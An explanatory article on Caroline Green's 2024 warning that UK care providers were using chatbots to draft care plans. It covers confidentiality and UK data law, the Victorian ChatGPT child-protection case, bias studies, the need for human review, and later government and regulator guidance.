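# Caroline Green's warnings about chatbots writing care plans

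## What Green warned about in 2024, and what a care plan is for

Adult social care is practical, social and emotional support for adults with a disability, illness or other need, at home or in a care home. Care providers, the organisations that deliver this support, keep a care plan for each person, which is a written record of what the person needs and wants and how staff will support them. In early 2024 Caroline Green, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, warned that some UK providers were using chatbots such as ChatGPT to write these plans. The Guardian reported her warning on 10 March.

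Green came to the subject through her doctorate on human rights in care homes for older people in England, which King's College London's *Dr Caroline Green* dates to 2016–2019. At the time of the warning she was an Early Career Research Fellow at the Institute for Ethics in AI. Her current staff page there, *Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green*, uses the name she now publishes under and lists her as Director of Research and Head of Public Engagement. She does not oppose the technology. As a research fellow she was already leading a project to build an AI tool for family carers, according to Reuben College, the Oxford college where she was also a fellow.

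### The pilot study

The warning rested on a pilot study. *AI in Social Care event at Reuben opens up discussion*, a short news item from Reuben College, reports that the study found some care providers had been using generative AI chatbots to create care plans. (Generative AI produces new text, images or other content on request.) The college warned that staff who type personal data into a chatbot put confidentiality at risk, and that carers who follow faulty guidance from it could unintentionally cause harm.

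*Oxford Study Warns of AI use in Creating Social Care Plans* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, covers the same ground and adds Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, to the tools involved. It also lists substandard output as a third risk, separate from wrong information. Neither account explains the difference, but a plan can contain nothing false and still be poor because it is thin or would suit almost anybody.

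According to Akin, Green also thought chatbots could help with "administrative heavy work" and let people "revisit care plans more often". Revisiting plans matters because people's needs change, sometimes within days of a fall or a hospital stay, and a plan that nobody has had time to update can mislead staff as badly as one with a chatbot's mistake in it. If drafting takes less time, plans may stay more accurate.

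Reuben College listed two further benefits that have little to do with care plans. One is PainChek, a phone app that uses facial recognition, not a chatbot, to assess whether a person who cannot speak is in pain. The other is help for untrained people looking after a relative.

Neither account states how many providers Green studied, how she chose them, what method she used or when she did the fieldwork, and she does not appear to have published a report of the pilot. The available evidence supports the claim that the practice existed in early 2024, but not any estimate of how common it was. It also does not show whether the staff involved typed in names and diagnoses or removed them first, or whether a colleague checked the drafts. Both accounts describe harm as something that could happen without reporting a case, so it is unclear whether anyone was harmed.

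The basic finding is still easy to believe, because the idea was circulating in the sector. *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social care in the UK*, an undated article from Care England, which represents providers, raised the possibility of ChatGPT writing care plans. Care workers later described using it this way, but they did so to a project Green co-hosted, so their accounts are not wholly independent of hers.

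### What a care plan does

Care plans vary in layout between providers, but their contents are fairly standard. A plan covers the person's health conditions and medicines, mobility and any equipment they need, eating and drinking, washing and dressing, skin care, communication, and known risks such as falls or choking. A good plan also records what makes the support bearable, such as what the person likes to be called, when they get up, who matters to them, and which jobs they want to keep doing themselves.

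In a care home, a nurse, senior carer or manager usually writes the plan. In home care, the writer is more often a supervisor who visits before the service starts. The writer should work from an assessment and from conversation with the person, and with family where appropriate. In England, the local council may also have written a care and support plan under the Care Act 2014, setting out which needs it will meet. The provider's plan turns this into day-to-day instructions for carers.

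Staff on shift use the care plan. Someone who has supported the same person for three years hardly needs it, but an agency worker covering an evening shift or a new starter on a first home visit may have little else to go on. Inspectors, relatives and visiting health professionals also read care plans.

Suppose a man has had trouble swallowing since a stroke and needs his drinks thickened. If his care plan leaves this out, a worker who has never met him may hand him an ordinary cup of tea, and he may choke. If the plan says he needs help to dress when he can do it himself given enough time, staff will dress him, and after some months he may lose the ability. Mistakes also last because reviewers often start from the old text.

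The plan also affects how the person feels about their care. A 2025 University of Oxford profile of Green, *Dr Caroline Green is keeping social care human*, uses the example of helping someone to shower. The task is the same whoever does it, but the quality of the contact determines whether the person feels comfortable or ashamed. A plan that reads "assist with shower" is accurate but doesn't help a new worker make the person comfortable.

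### How a chatbot writes one

A chatbot runs on a language model, which builds text one small piece at a time. Developers train the model on an enormous quantity of writing until it predicts well which word, or part of a word, comes next, then train it further to give useful answers. When a care worker types a request, the model calculates how likely each possible next piece is, adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. If the chatbot is working only from that request, it has no information about the resident beyond what the worker typed. The model tends to fill gaps in the request with whatever usually appears at that point in similar documents. This sometimes produces a hallucination, a statement that seems true but is made up.

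In April 2025 Green's institute, the Institute for Ethics in AI, published a white paper on the subject. *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* put the limitation more strongly, claiming that language models have no understanding of the world and cannot put things in context. That is too sweeping for current models, which use context well when they have it, but no model can allow for a fact that nobody gave it. The paper gives the example of a worker who asks how to help someone up after a fall. The answer may sound sensible without being the safest method, and it may be out of date if good practice has changed since the model was trained.

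Care staff can use such models through two kinds of product. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is meant for the general public. It has no built-in link to the care provider's records, and a worker can open it on a personal phone without the manager knowing. Care-planning software is made for care providers, and some of it now uses generative AI to draft notes, assessments or plans. In the University of Oxford profile, Green described how a caregiver records someone's day and the system turns the recording into a plan or report. The language model may be much the same in both kinds of product, but they differ in the material the model works from, the contract that governs the data, and whether the provider knows staff are using it.

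Many providers already have digital systems that could include such a tool. *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026) reports that, in an official survey of English providers from February and March 2025, digital care records were among the most common technologies for running the business, although 27% of respondents used no technology in the care itself. According to both summaries, Green's warning in March 2024 was about public chatbots. It applies only partly to care-planning software. Chatbots and care-planning software can both produce wrong or generic text, but the risk to confidentiality depends heavily on which one the worker uses.

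### The Oxford statement of February 2024

Green had intervened publicly before the newspaper story. On 1 February 2024, just over five weeks earlier, representatives of thirty organisations and individuals from the sector met at Reuben College to discuss generative AI. Green organised the meeting with the college, the Digital Care Hub and Casson Consulting. In her blog post of 19 February, *Generative AI in Adult Social Care* (Green, 2024), she described the meeting as a first step towards defining responsible use in a field where about 1.6 million people work in England alone.

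The group's joint statement, which the Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) hosts, already mentions that chatbots were generating care plans. It attributes some risks to the limits of the technology, since a model may reproduce bias or give untrue or unsafe information. It attributes others to irresponsible use, such as entering personal data, failing to get informed consent from the people the output is about, and failing to check the output for safety and reliability.

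Separating careless use from faults in the technology is useful because the two have different remedies. A provider can deal with careless use itself by setting rules for what staff may type in and who must read the draft. It cannot stop a model from making things up, so it can only try to catch the errors before the plan reaches staff on shift. Most of the content of the March summaries fits this division, since confidentiality is a matter of use and faulty guidance is a matter of the technology. The statement also mentions consent, which neither summary includes.

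The signatories also wanted any account of responsible use to start from an understanding of care in which human rights and "trusting human relationships" are central. They meant relationships between people who draw on care (the sector's phrase for those who receive it) and those who provide it, and also with family carers, social workers and inspectors. This concern was in writing before the March press coverage, though someone who read only the March summaries would think the warning was about data and errors. In the University of Oxford's *Experts call for responsible use of generative AI in adult social care*, a news item from the same February, Green said that with inappropriate use "some fundamental values defining what quality care looks like are at stake".

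In this part of the statement, the signatories gave their view of what care is for. They offered no evidence that a chatbot had damaged anyone's relationship with a carer. Care workers at a roundtable that May raised a more concrete version of the worry, Green recalled two years later in *The future of AI in social care*, an interview on the website of Birdie, a company that sells software to home-care agencies. They feared having to look at their phones all the time to take notes, and that the people they were supporting would think they were not paying attention.

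In the statement, the purpose of AI is to make care better and to help people who draw on care lead more autonomous lives. Nobody at the February meeting called for a ban. The endorsers included national associations of providers and The Care Workers' Charity, but also technology suppliers such as The Access Group and System C, which had a commercial interest in the outcome. They agreed that guidance was missing and promised to write a shared framework by autumn 2024. That work became the Oxford Project, a collaboration co-hosted by Green, which settled on a definition of responsible use and published guidance in 2025.

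### What care workers said they were doing

The Oxford Project interviewed care workers, and its findings are the closest thing in print to a follow-up of the pilot. The Institute for Ethics in AI reported in the white paper that many of the workers had not used generative AI, mainly because they were unsure of the policy and had other systems to support them. Those who had used it often drafted activity plans, care plans or meeting notes with a public chatbot or a care-specific product. The project heard that this was particularly common among staff whose first language is not English.

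Some of these workers may have known what the plan should contain and wanted help putting it into written English. The risk to confidentiality is the same whether the chatbot supplies the content or only the wording. The risk of a generic plan is probably smaller when the worker supplies the content, though a person writing in a second language may also find it harder to notice when a fluent sentence has changed the meaning.

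Besides drafting, workers described using chatbots to check the symptoms of people they supported and get ideas about what might be wrong, which is arguably riskier than paperwork. Others used them to write letters and emails. People told the project that these tools eased heavy administrative loads, but many of them also worried about breaching data privacy or not understanding the technology's limits. The white paper gives no counts for any of this, only descriptions such as "many" and "particularly common".

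It is easy to see why care workers would want a faster way to write. The Care Workers' Charity's *Careworkers’ guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* (2024) came out of the May roundtable. In it, frontline staff from England, Wales and Scotland described working whole days without a break and doing much of their work unpaid. They thought AI could help if people used it correctly. They also asked employers for clear policies on if, when and how staff may use it. Many of the project's interviewees were staying away from AI because they had no such policies.

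Use appears to have grown since. In October 2026, Lepone reported in *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* that most of the 26 care leaders who answered a survey by Care England, Green's institute and two partners used AI daily. The sample was small, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), published a week earlier, still described many providers as in the early stages of exploring AI.

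## Before drafting: what personal information may go into a chatbot

A chatbot can write a care plan for a particular person only if the worker first describes that person. Part of Green's 2024 warning was that staff who type personal data into a chatbot put confidentiality at risk. The level of risk depends on what the worker types, which account they use, and what the care provider has agreed with the company behind the chatbot.

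### An invented example

Irena Nowak is an invented care home resident. She is 84, has early dementia and diabetes, speaks Polish with her daughter and prefers to wash in the evening. A worker in a hurry might type:

> Write a care plan for Irena Nowak, born 3 May 1942, who lives at Elm Lodge. She has early dementia and diabetes. She speaks Polish with her daughter and prefers to wash in the evening.

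A more careful colleague might take out the name, date of birth and address:

> Write a care plan for an 84-year-old woman with early dementia and diabetes. She speaks Polish with her daughter and prefers to wash in the evening.

A stranger who read only the second prompt probably could not tell who she was. But if she is the only Polish speaker at Elm Lodge, anyone who works there would recognise her at once. Someone with access to the worker's account might also work it out, because an email address or an earlier chat could point to the home. Under UK law, information is personal data if someone can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, including by combining it with other information. Removing the name therefore lowers the risk, but the prompt may still be personal data, and the care provider still knows whose plan it is.

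The worker could remove more detail by giving an age range and leaving out that the woman speaks Polish. But the chatbot would then have less information, and a new member of staff would not learn from the draft which language she uses with her family.

### Where the information can go

When the worker presses send, the text goes to the chatbot company's computers. Whenever that text identifies Mrs Nowak and her provider has no arrangement with the company, the worker has disclosed her health information to an outsider, even if nobody there reads it. The damage is often hard to see, but the provider may have broken the law, and Mrs Nowak or her daughter may be upset to find out.

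Storing the text harms her only if someone gains access to it and then recognises her or misuses it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, keeps content from personal accounts on its own and its contractors' systems in the US and elsewhere. It removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already separated the text from the account or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. A limited number of staff and contractors may read chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. OpenAI logs this access and asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review.

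The worker's own phone is probably a bigger danger than an OpenAI employee reading a particular care plan, which is unlikely. The chat stays in the history of a personal account, where a relative who borrows the phone may see it, and the care provider cannot delete it when the worker changes jobs.

The chatbot's provider may also use the text to train its models, but only if the account's terms and settings allow it. On a personal ChatGPT account, they usually do. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says that chats are shared for training by default on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and that switching this off keeps only new conversations out of training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes an exception that a worker could easily miss. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, the company may train on the whole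 conversation.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has moved towards the same position since Green's warning. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company told people with personal accounts to choose whether it could train on their chats. It keeps the chats for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they do not. Anthropic presented this as a choice for users, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the company had previously trained on chats only if users switched the setting on.

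Both companies say they reduce the personal information in this material before training. Anthropic says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it also separates each chat from the user's ID. That protects the care worker, who is the user, but not Mrs Nowak if her name is in the text, so her privacy depends on the filtering. Even if nothing leaks, a company has taken facts she gave for her care and used them for its own purpose. By 2026, Green was criticising companies for extracting care data.

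The most alarming possibility is that a model trained on the chat later repeats it to a stranger. Researchers have shown that language models can reproduce some of their training text, most readily text that appeared many times, so the risk from a care plan typed once looks remote. The model would have to retain the details, another user would have to ask something that drew them out, and that user would have to realise they concerned a real person. Anthropic says its models do not store text like a database and that it trains Claude not to repeat personal data, though this is the company's own account of its product.

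A more ordinary leak could happen within one account. ChatGPT's memory feature can carry details from one chat into later ones, so a worker who drafts plans for several residents could find one resident's details in another's plan, unless they turn memory off or use a temporary chat.

The 2025 white paper took a more qualified position on privacy than the 2024 warning. The Institute for Ethics in AI noted that data protection law binds both developers of generative AI and organisations that deploy it. It also said that developers may have trained models on personal information, deliberately or not, and that a model may reveal or infer personal details in its answers. It added that even anonymised data can sometimes be traced to a person, and that users may struggle to find out what happens to the data they enter.

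All of that is fair, and the emphasis makes sense in a list of technical limitations. But the passage mostly covers the less likely exposures and says little about the certain one, which is a worker sending a resident's details to an outside company. It also doesn't distinguish personal accounts from business ones, although their terms differ a great deal.

### Business accounts and the staff who do not use them

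A provider can avoid much of this by paying for a different kind of account. OpenAI does not train on content from its business products by default. Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to its commercial services, such as Claude for Work, or to its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic normally deletes text sent through the API within 30 days, with exceptions for legal requirements and enforcement of its rules, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Suppliers of care-planning software can buy access on terms like these and pass the protection on to care providers.

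The default can be changed, so the provider still has a setting to check. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* explains that an employer's administrator may opt in to sharing staff chats for training, and may also be able to read, export and delete them. OpenAI saves business chats until the user deletes them, although customers on its Enterprise plan can set a storage limit of 90 days or more.

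The worry about chatbots being trained on personal information is therefore weak for business accounts. It remains strong for personal accounts, and a provider that has bought a business account cannot assume that staff use it. Lacey (2026), in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, a briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), reported informal or "shadow" use of AI alongside the official tools. Some of the people SCIE spoke to thought that banning or withholding AI could increase this use. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* found that many social care providers cannot afford AI tools customised for the work.

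### The Victorian case

One well-documented case from Australia shows what can happen when staff use a public chatbot without clear rules, though it concerns child protection rather than adult social care. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) examines a report written for the Children's Court by a worker in the state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing. The court needed the report to decide whether a young child required protection. The parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child.

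The worker used ChatGPT to draft the report. The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the doll among the family's strengths, as a sign that the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys".

A team manager reviewed and signed off the report. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, one of the department's lawyers noticed the strange language and the poor risk assessment. The department withdrew the report, gave the court a new one and told the family. The error did not change any decision about the child. The mother, father and carer said they felt anxious and overwhelmed when they learned that their information had gone to OpenAI.

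The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing more professional, but denied entering personal information and claimed to have removed names first. Nobody could check this because the department's logs showed who had visited the ChatGPT website but not what they typed.

The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner found on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names. Colleagues said the worker had typed in clients' names when showing them how to use the tool, and names appeared throughout the suspect passages. It also seemed unlikely that someone trying to save time would remove every name and then put them back, especially someone who had missed the mistake about the doll. The office added that removing names is not always enough, because the remaining details may identify the person.

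Other staff may have done the same. The department reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT, such as American spelling or gushing descriptions of parents. The reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a chatbot or poor practice was to blame, so these 100 cases are only suspected uses. Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 staff had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. When the department emailed them to ask for examples of how they used generative AI, ten replied.

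The department had general policies on technology and privacy, but at the time it had no rules on when staff could use ChatGPT. The office found serious breaches of the state's privacy principles on accuracy and security. It ordered the department to forbid child protection staff from using such tools and to block the tools until 5 November 2026.

Information could leave a care home in the same way, although Victorian law does not apply in the UK and a court report about a child at risk has graver consequences than most care plans. The family's distress came from the disclosure. The investigation did not report that anyone at OpenAI had misused the details or that ChatGPT had repeated them to another user. A business account with an administrator might have let the department see what its worker typed, but only if the worker had used that account.

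### The legal steps in the UK

UK data protection law puts the main duty on the care provider, because the provider decides why and how its staff use residents' information. The Department of Health and Social Care reminded care organisations in its September 2026 guidance that their use of AI must not breach that law. The provider would have to take several steps before anyone typed a prompt for Mrs Nowak's plan.

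Information about her dementia and diabetes is health data, one of the "special categories" that get extra protection under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR). Recording that she speaks Polish may reveal her ethnic origin, which is another special category. An organisation may use special category data only if it meets one of a fixed list of conditions.

The provider also needs a lawful basis, which is a reason the law accepts for using personal data of any kind. A council can often rely on its public task. A private care home might rely on its legal duty to keep care records, or on its legitimate interests. For the extra condition, The Access Group, a software supplier, cites NHS guidance that the health or social care condition will generally apply when AI informs a professional's decision about someone's care. The use must still be necessary, and it would be hard to argue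 that a chatbot needs Mrs Nowak's full name and date of birth to help word her plan.

The next step is a data protection impact assessment, a written account of what data will go where, what could go wrong and how the provider will reduce the risk. NHS Digital's *Artificial intelligence guidance for IG professionals* describes this as a legal requirement before a health or care organisation introduces AI. A worker who opens ChatGPT on a personal phone skips the assessment, and inspectors may notice. VODG, which represents voluntary organisations that support disabled people, warns providers in *AI in Adult Social Care* to expect questions about who approved a tool and what assessment came first.

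After the assessment, the provider needs a contract with the supplier. If the supplier handles the data on the provider's behalf, the contract must limit it to the provider's instructions and require it to keep the data secure and to delete or return it when the contract ends. The provider should also find out which countries the data will pass through, because extra rules apply to transfers abroad. The provider is not a party to the terms of a care worker's personal account, which are between the worker and the company. *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* (Lepper, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was preparing guidance for public bodies on buying AI tools, which may help them with this step.

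Finally, the provider has to tell Mrs Nowak, in words she can follow, what it is doing with her information. She needs to know that staff use AI to help write her plan, which company receives her details and whom to contact if she is unhappy about it. She would learn little from a line about "digital tools" in a long privacy notice.

A business account makes the contract easier to arrange, but the provider still has to complete the other steps. If it lets staff use the account before then, it could break the law even if no part of anyone's care plan is used to train a model.

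### Consent and mental capacity

Consent is one of several lawful bases for using personal data, which is partly why people often confuse the two. Care providers often have a better basis than consent. Under data protection law, consent must be freely given, and the person must be able to withdraw it. Someone who depends on a care home for meals and medicines may not feel free to refuse. If Mrs Nowak withdrew her consent, the home would still have to keep a care plan for her.

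A provider may therefore have a lawful basis for using AI without asking for her consent, although it must still tell her. Even if she agrees, the provider still needs the impact assessment and the contract. Asking her may be right for other reasons, such as respect for her wishes or the separate duty of confidentiality. The Oxford statement of February 2024 counted a failure to get informed consent as irresponsible use. That is a reasonable standard of good practice, but stricter than data protection law, which does not always require consent.

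Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, capacity relates to a particular decision at a particular time. So even with dementia, Mrs Nowak may well be able to decide whether staff should put her details into a chatbot, especially if someone explains the choice in Polish. If she cannot, her daughter does not automatically have the power to agree for her.

Councils were still unsure how to handle these questions in the summer of 2026. Lacey's work for SCIE, a charity that advises the sector on good practice, drew on discussions with four technology suppliers and two sector partners. On 5 August SCIE held its first "AI Practice Surgery", a facilitated session where councils could raise problems and compare practice. Fifty-four people from a range of councils and adult social care roles attended.

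The Department of Health and Social Care funded the work. SCIE describes the result as an intelligence briefing, not formal research, and the briefing does not name the participants. It can show which problems worried them, but not how common those problems are, and it reflects councils more than care homes or home-care agencies.

Consent, which SCIE had made the focus of the session, was the most prominent theme. Councils differed in what they told people, whether they asked for agreement and which lawful basis they used. Contributors doubted that consent means much when a person relies on the service or does not understand what the AI is doing. They wanted to know how much someone has to understand, and when a council should rely on its statutory duties instead of explicit consent.

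They had mostly questions about mental capacity. They asked whether staff should use AI at all to transcribe or summarise capacity assessments and best interests decisions, and what to do when a person cannot agree or object. They also raised AI-generated inference and human review, which matter more once there is a draft to check.

Contributors had asked for national guidance, and on 20 November 2026 the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care jointly issued *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). The guidance is mainly for councils in England, but its principles extend to other organisations that provide social care. It covers data protection, among other topics, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). Because it is non-statutory, each provider still has to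 establish its own lawful basis for each use of AI.

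## Checking the draft: errors, bias and plans that do not fit the person

A chatbot takes seconds to write a page of tidy prose about a resident, and then somebody has to decide whether the page is right. The careful worker in the invented example typed Irena Nowak's age, conditions and habits but not her name. The chatbot might answer with a draft like this one, where the notes in brackets mark the faults:

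> **Communication:** She has early dementia. Speak clearly, use short sentences and give her time to answer. *(Omission: she speaks Polish with her daughter.)*
>
> **Diabetes:** She takes metformin tablets twice a day with food. *(Invention: the worker typed only "diabetes".)*
>
> **Personal care:** She prefers to wash in the evening. Promote her independence and treat her with dignity and respect at all times. *(Generic: the second sentence would fit any resident.)*

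A reviewer can catch the invented detail by checking Mrs Nowak's medicines record, which might show that she injects insulin. Insulin can cause low blood sugar, but metformin taken alone rarely does, so a new worker who trusted the draft might blame sudden confusion on her dementia when she urgently needs sugar.

The omission is harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. Someone who rereads the prompt would see what is missing, but a manager who sees only the finished draft would have to know already that the person speaks Polish. The omission could matter a good deal later, since some people with dementia lose a second language before their first.

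The generic sentence is true, so a reviewer who checks only for accuracy will pass it. A reviewer can catch such sentences by imagining another resident's name at the top of the page. If the sentence still fits, staff learn nothing about Mrs Nowak from it. Someone who has helped her wash could replace it with a useful detail, for example that she washes her own face and arms if a carer hands her the flannel.

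### What to compare the draft with

In its 2025 white paper, the Institute for Ethics in AI listed several ways generative AI goes wrong, and these problems need different checks.

When a model lacks context, it can give advice that is generally sensible but wrong for the person concerned. The white paper warned that such advice could even create a safeguarding problem. For example, a draft might suggest that Mrs Nowak's daughter look after her bank card, which sounds reasonable unless staff suspect the daughter of taking her mother's money. The worker may well have left that suspicion out of the prompt, so the reviewer has to compare the draft with the whole record and with what Mrs Nowak's regular carers know.

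A hallucination usually appears as a specific detail that nobody supplied, such as a dose, a date or a past fall. The detail makes the draft more convincing, but the reviewer can check it. If the detail is not in the assessment, the medicines record or a hospital letter, the reviewer should find out where it came from or delete it.

A draft can also recommend poor or outdated practice while getting every fact about the resident right. The white paper gives the example of helping someone up after a fall. A draft for Mrs Nowak might tell two carers to lift her under the arms, which UK trainers have long discouraged because it can injure her shoulders and the carers' backs. Her record would not reveal the mistake, so the reviewer needs the provider's policy on moving people and any advice a physiotherapist has given about her. Many chatbots can now search the web, which makes outdated advice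 less likely, but the web contains old advice too. A worker who asked the chatbot because they did not know the answer will also find it hard to judge the reply.

Bias affects what the draft includes and how it describes the person. The institute thought this bias most troubling when the person who prompts the system and acts on the answer is biased too. For example, a manager who assumes that Polish families look after their own relatives would see nothing odd in a plan that left all of Mrs Nowak's emotional support to her daughter. The reviewer would need a second draft, based on the same facts about somebody of a different sex or background, to detect the bias, and hardly anyone checking a care plan has one.

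### Rickman's study of gender bias

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made that comparison with real records from a London council, in which social workers described older people's needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, used 617 of these records, 361 about women and 256 about men. Meta's Llama 3 model produced a second version of each with only the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman excluded texts that would make no sense after a swap, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy.

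Four models then summarised both versions. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were from 2024, and Google's T5 and Meta's BART were from 2019. Each model used six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries in all. Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* reported 29,616 pairs, which is twice the real number.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women, but Gemma's did. The word "unable" appeared 373 times in Gemma's summaries of men and 276 times in those of women, and "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, a man went into hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The summary of a woman with the same notes referred to "subsequent health complications", and a reviewer who read only that summary would find nothing false in it.

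The average differences were less stark than the examples. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and about 8% more about mental health. Rickman argues that such differences could influence how quickly a manager acts and how much care a person gets. That is plausible, but the study did not test whether the differences changed readers' decisions.

Rickman also searched the summaries for made-up diagnoses, using a list of 54 medical terms. The search found 18 out of about 1.6 million possible errors, or roughly one for every 1,650 summaries, so Gemma's main fault was leaving things out. The low rate is reassuring about summaries, but much less so about a plan written from a two-line prompt, which leaves a chatbot more gaps to fill than a full description does. A search for diagnoses would also miss an invented tablet or preference.

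The models are no longer current. Rickman tested the first generation of Gemma, and Google said when the study came out that Gemma was already in its third, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. The results therefore cannot show how a chatbot or care-planning product behaves in late 2026. But two models of similar size and age can differ sharply on the same records, as the study found, so a provider needs test results for the model its own software uses. Those may be hard to get, since Digital Health reported that it was unclear which models councils were using.

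Research on medical uses has also found bias, with similar limits. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, covered sixteen studies that looked for gender bias. Fifteen found it, mostly in models that newer ones have since replaced. For *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2026), Akhras, Antaki and colleagues had three specialists rate answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave in July 2024. The researchers designed the questions to bring out bias, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would appear in ordinary use.

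### Errors in real records

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, published a report in February 2026 on mistakes that reach official files. It covers AI transcription tools, which turn recorded conversations into text and can draft documents from it. The researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils who had used the tools, as well as senior staff who bought or evaluated them, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026). The interviews took place in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. The report covers both adults' and children's services, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on adult social care.

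The most alarming errors were false warnings in official records that a person was thinking of suicide. Such an error could lead to an intrusive intervention and could be passed from one service to the next. CARE (2026), a Christian charity that campaigns on public policy, describes these false warnings in its summary and adds that 85 councils were using transcription tools in social care.

Interviews can show that such errors happen, but not how often. The participants also worked for councils, where the documents and the time available for checking differ from those in a care home. Checking should be easier with transcription in one respect, because the reviewer may be able to go back to the transcript. If a worker prompts a chatbot from memory, the reviewer can check the draft only against the prompt.

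There are far fewer evaluations of care plans written by AI. The closest is probably *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality of Large Language Model–Generated Nursing Care*, a simulation study from December 2025. Researchers can use a simulation to test whether a model treats otherwise similar patients differently, but not whether a plan suits someone, because there is no real person to ask. No published study appears to have compared AI-written and staff-written plans for the same people in UK adult social care.

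In its guidance of 29 September 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care also said there was limited evidence that generative AI can create "truly personalised" care plans. It required staff to check the accuracy of any plan that AI had helped to produce. Staff who do this should catch the metformin in Mrs Nowak's draft, but they might not catch the sentence about dignity and respect, which is accurate but useless. Checking for accuracy does not address the department's doubt about personalisation, so a reviewer should also ask whether the plan could belong to someone else.

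### Whether human review is enough

The obvious response to Green's warning about faulty guidance is to have a member of staff check, correct and sign off the draft. This review works best when the draft contradicts something on file and the reviewer checks the file. It can still fail even then. In the Victorian child protection case, a manager signed off a report that contradicted itself about a child's doll.

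Contributors to SCIE's 2026 briefing described a subtler problem, though the briefing gathered concerns and did not measure them. Lacey reports their worry that some tools add inferences to what they transcribe, so that nobody can tell what the person said from what the AI concluded. Suppose Mrs Nowak's daughter remarks that her mother has eaten little since moving in, and the software writes that Mrs Nowak has low mood. The reviewer may then start to see low mood, when Mrs Nowak is eating little because of a sore mouth. Contributors feared that summaries could shape a practitioner's judgement in this way even though the practitioner remained formally responsible for the record.

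One remedy would be for the software to show the source of each statement, so that "low mood" appeared as the AI's suggestion and "eating little" as the daughter's remark. Councils were still asking how records should show where AI had helped with drafting.

They also worried about deskilling, especially among students and newly qualified staff who start using AI before they have learned to record and analyse for themselves. A worker who has never written a plan from scratch may not know what a good one contains, and so may not notice what is missing. Fluent writing makes omissions harder to notice because a polished paragraph looks finished. A reviewer could partly guard against this by listing the essentials from the assessment before opening the draft.

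Contributors widely supported keeping a "human in the loop", but asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy workplace. According to the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, a notice about the Ada Lovelace report, the social workers interviewed for that report took full responsibility for the tools but differed widely on how reliable the tools were and what human oversight meant. Some presumably checked far more closely than others.

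The October 2026 survey of 26 care leaders suggests that providers have similar difficulties. Lepone reports that most respondents felt somewhat or very confident with AI, although they had little formal training. AI had also given them the new work of checking its output for accuracy, completeness, and bias or discrimination. They named unclear governance requirements as their greatest challenge, and many had written their own policies.

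Green's institute co-produced this small survey, so it is not independent support for her position. It is also only part of a larger qualitative study. Dementia Community's *Report documenting care leaders’ experiences of using AI published* says that a fuller report, with findings from 20 interviews, is due before the end of 2026. The point about checking still matters because if a manager saves an hour on drafting and spends fifty minutes verifying, the provider has gained little. Skipping the verification would save the full hour but put someone's care at risk.

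In a larger survey, Birdie questioned 122 UK home-care providers in spring 2026. ChatGPT was the most common AI tool, used by 63%, and only 66% had a formal AI policy. Birdie sells software, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of general-purpose chatbots. But judging by these figures, Green's original concern seems to have still applied two years later, and staff without a policy may have no agreed way to review a draft.

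### Who answers for the mistakes

Care workers had considered this at their roundtable in May 2024. In the statement published by The Care Workers' Charity, they told colleagues to verify anything a chatbot suggests before acting on it. But they expected employers to accept full responsibility for any harm from AI if staff had followed the procedures correctly. They also asked for proper training, with AI awareness included in the Care Certificate, the standard induction for new care staff. And they wanted inspectors who understood the technology.

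This seems a fair division. A worker can compare a draft with the record, but only the employer can allow time for that, choose the software and decide who signs off the plan. The workers described much of their training as unpaid, so checking AI drafts clearly risks becoming another job they do in their own time.

The white paper noted in April 2025 that the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and adult social care in England, had published nothing clear on how to bring AI into care. The CQC issued its first formal statement on the subject on 21 May 2026, according to VODG. It judges providers under the existing standards of care, looking at how they choose, oversee and monitor their AI systems, and expects AI to support human decisions. It does not approve individual AI products and has no separate rules for AI.

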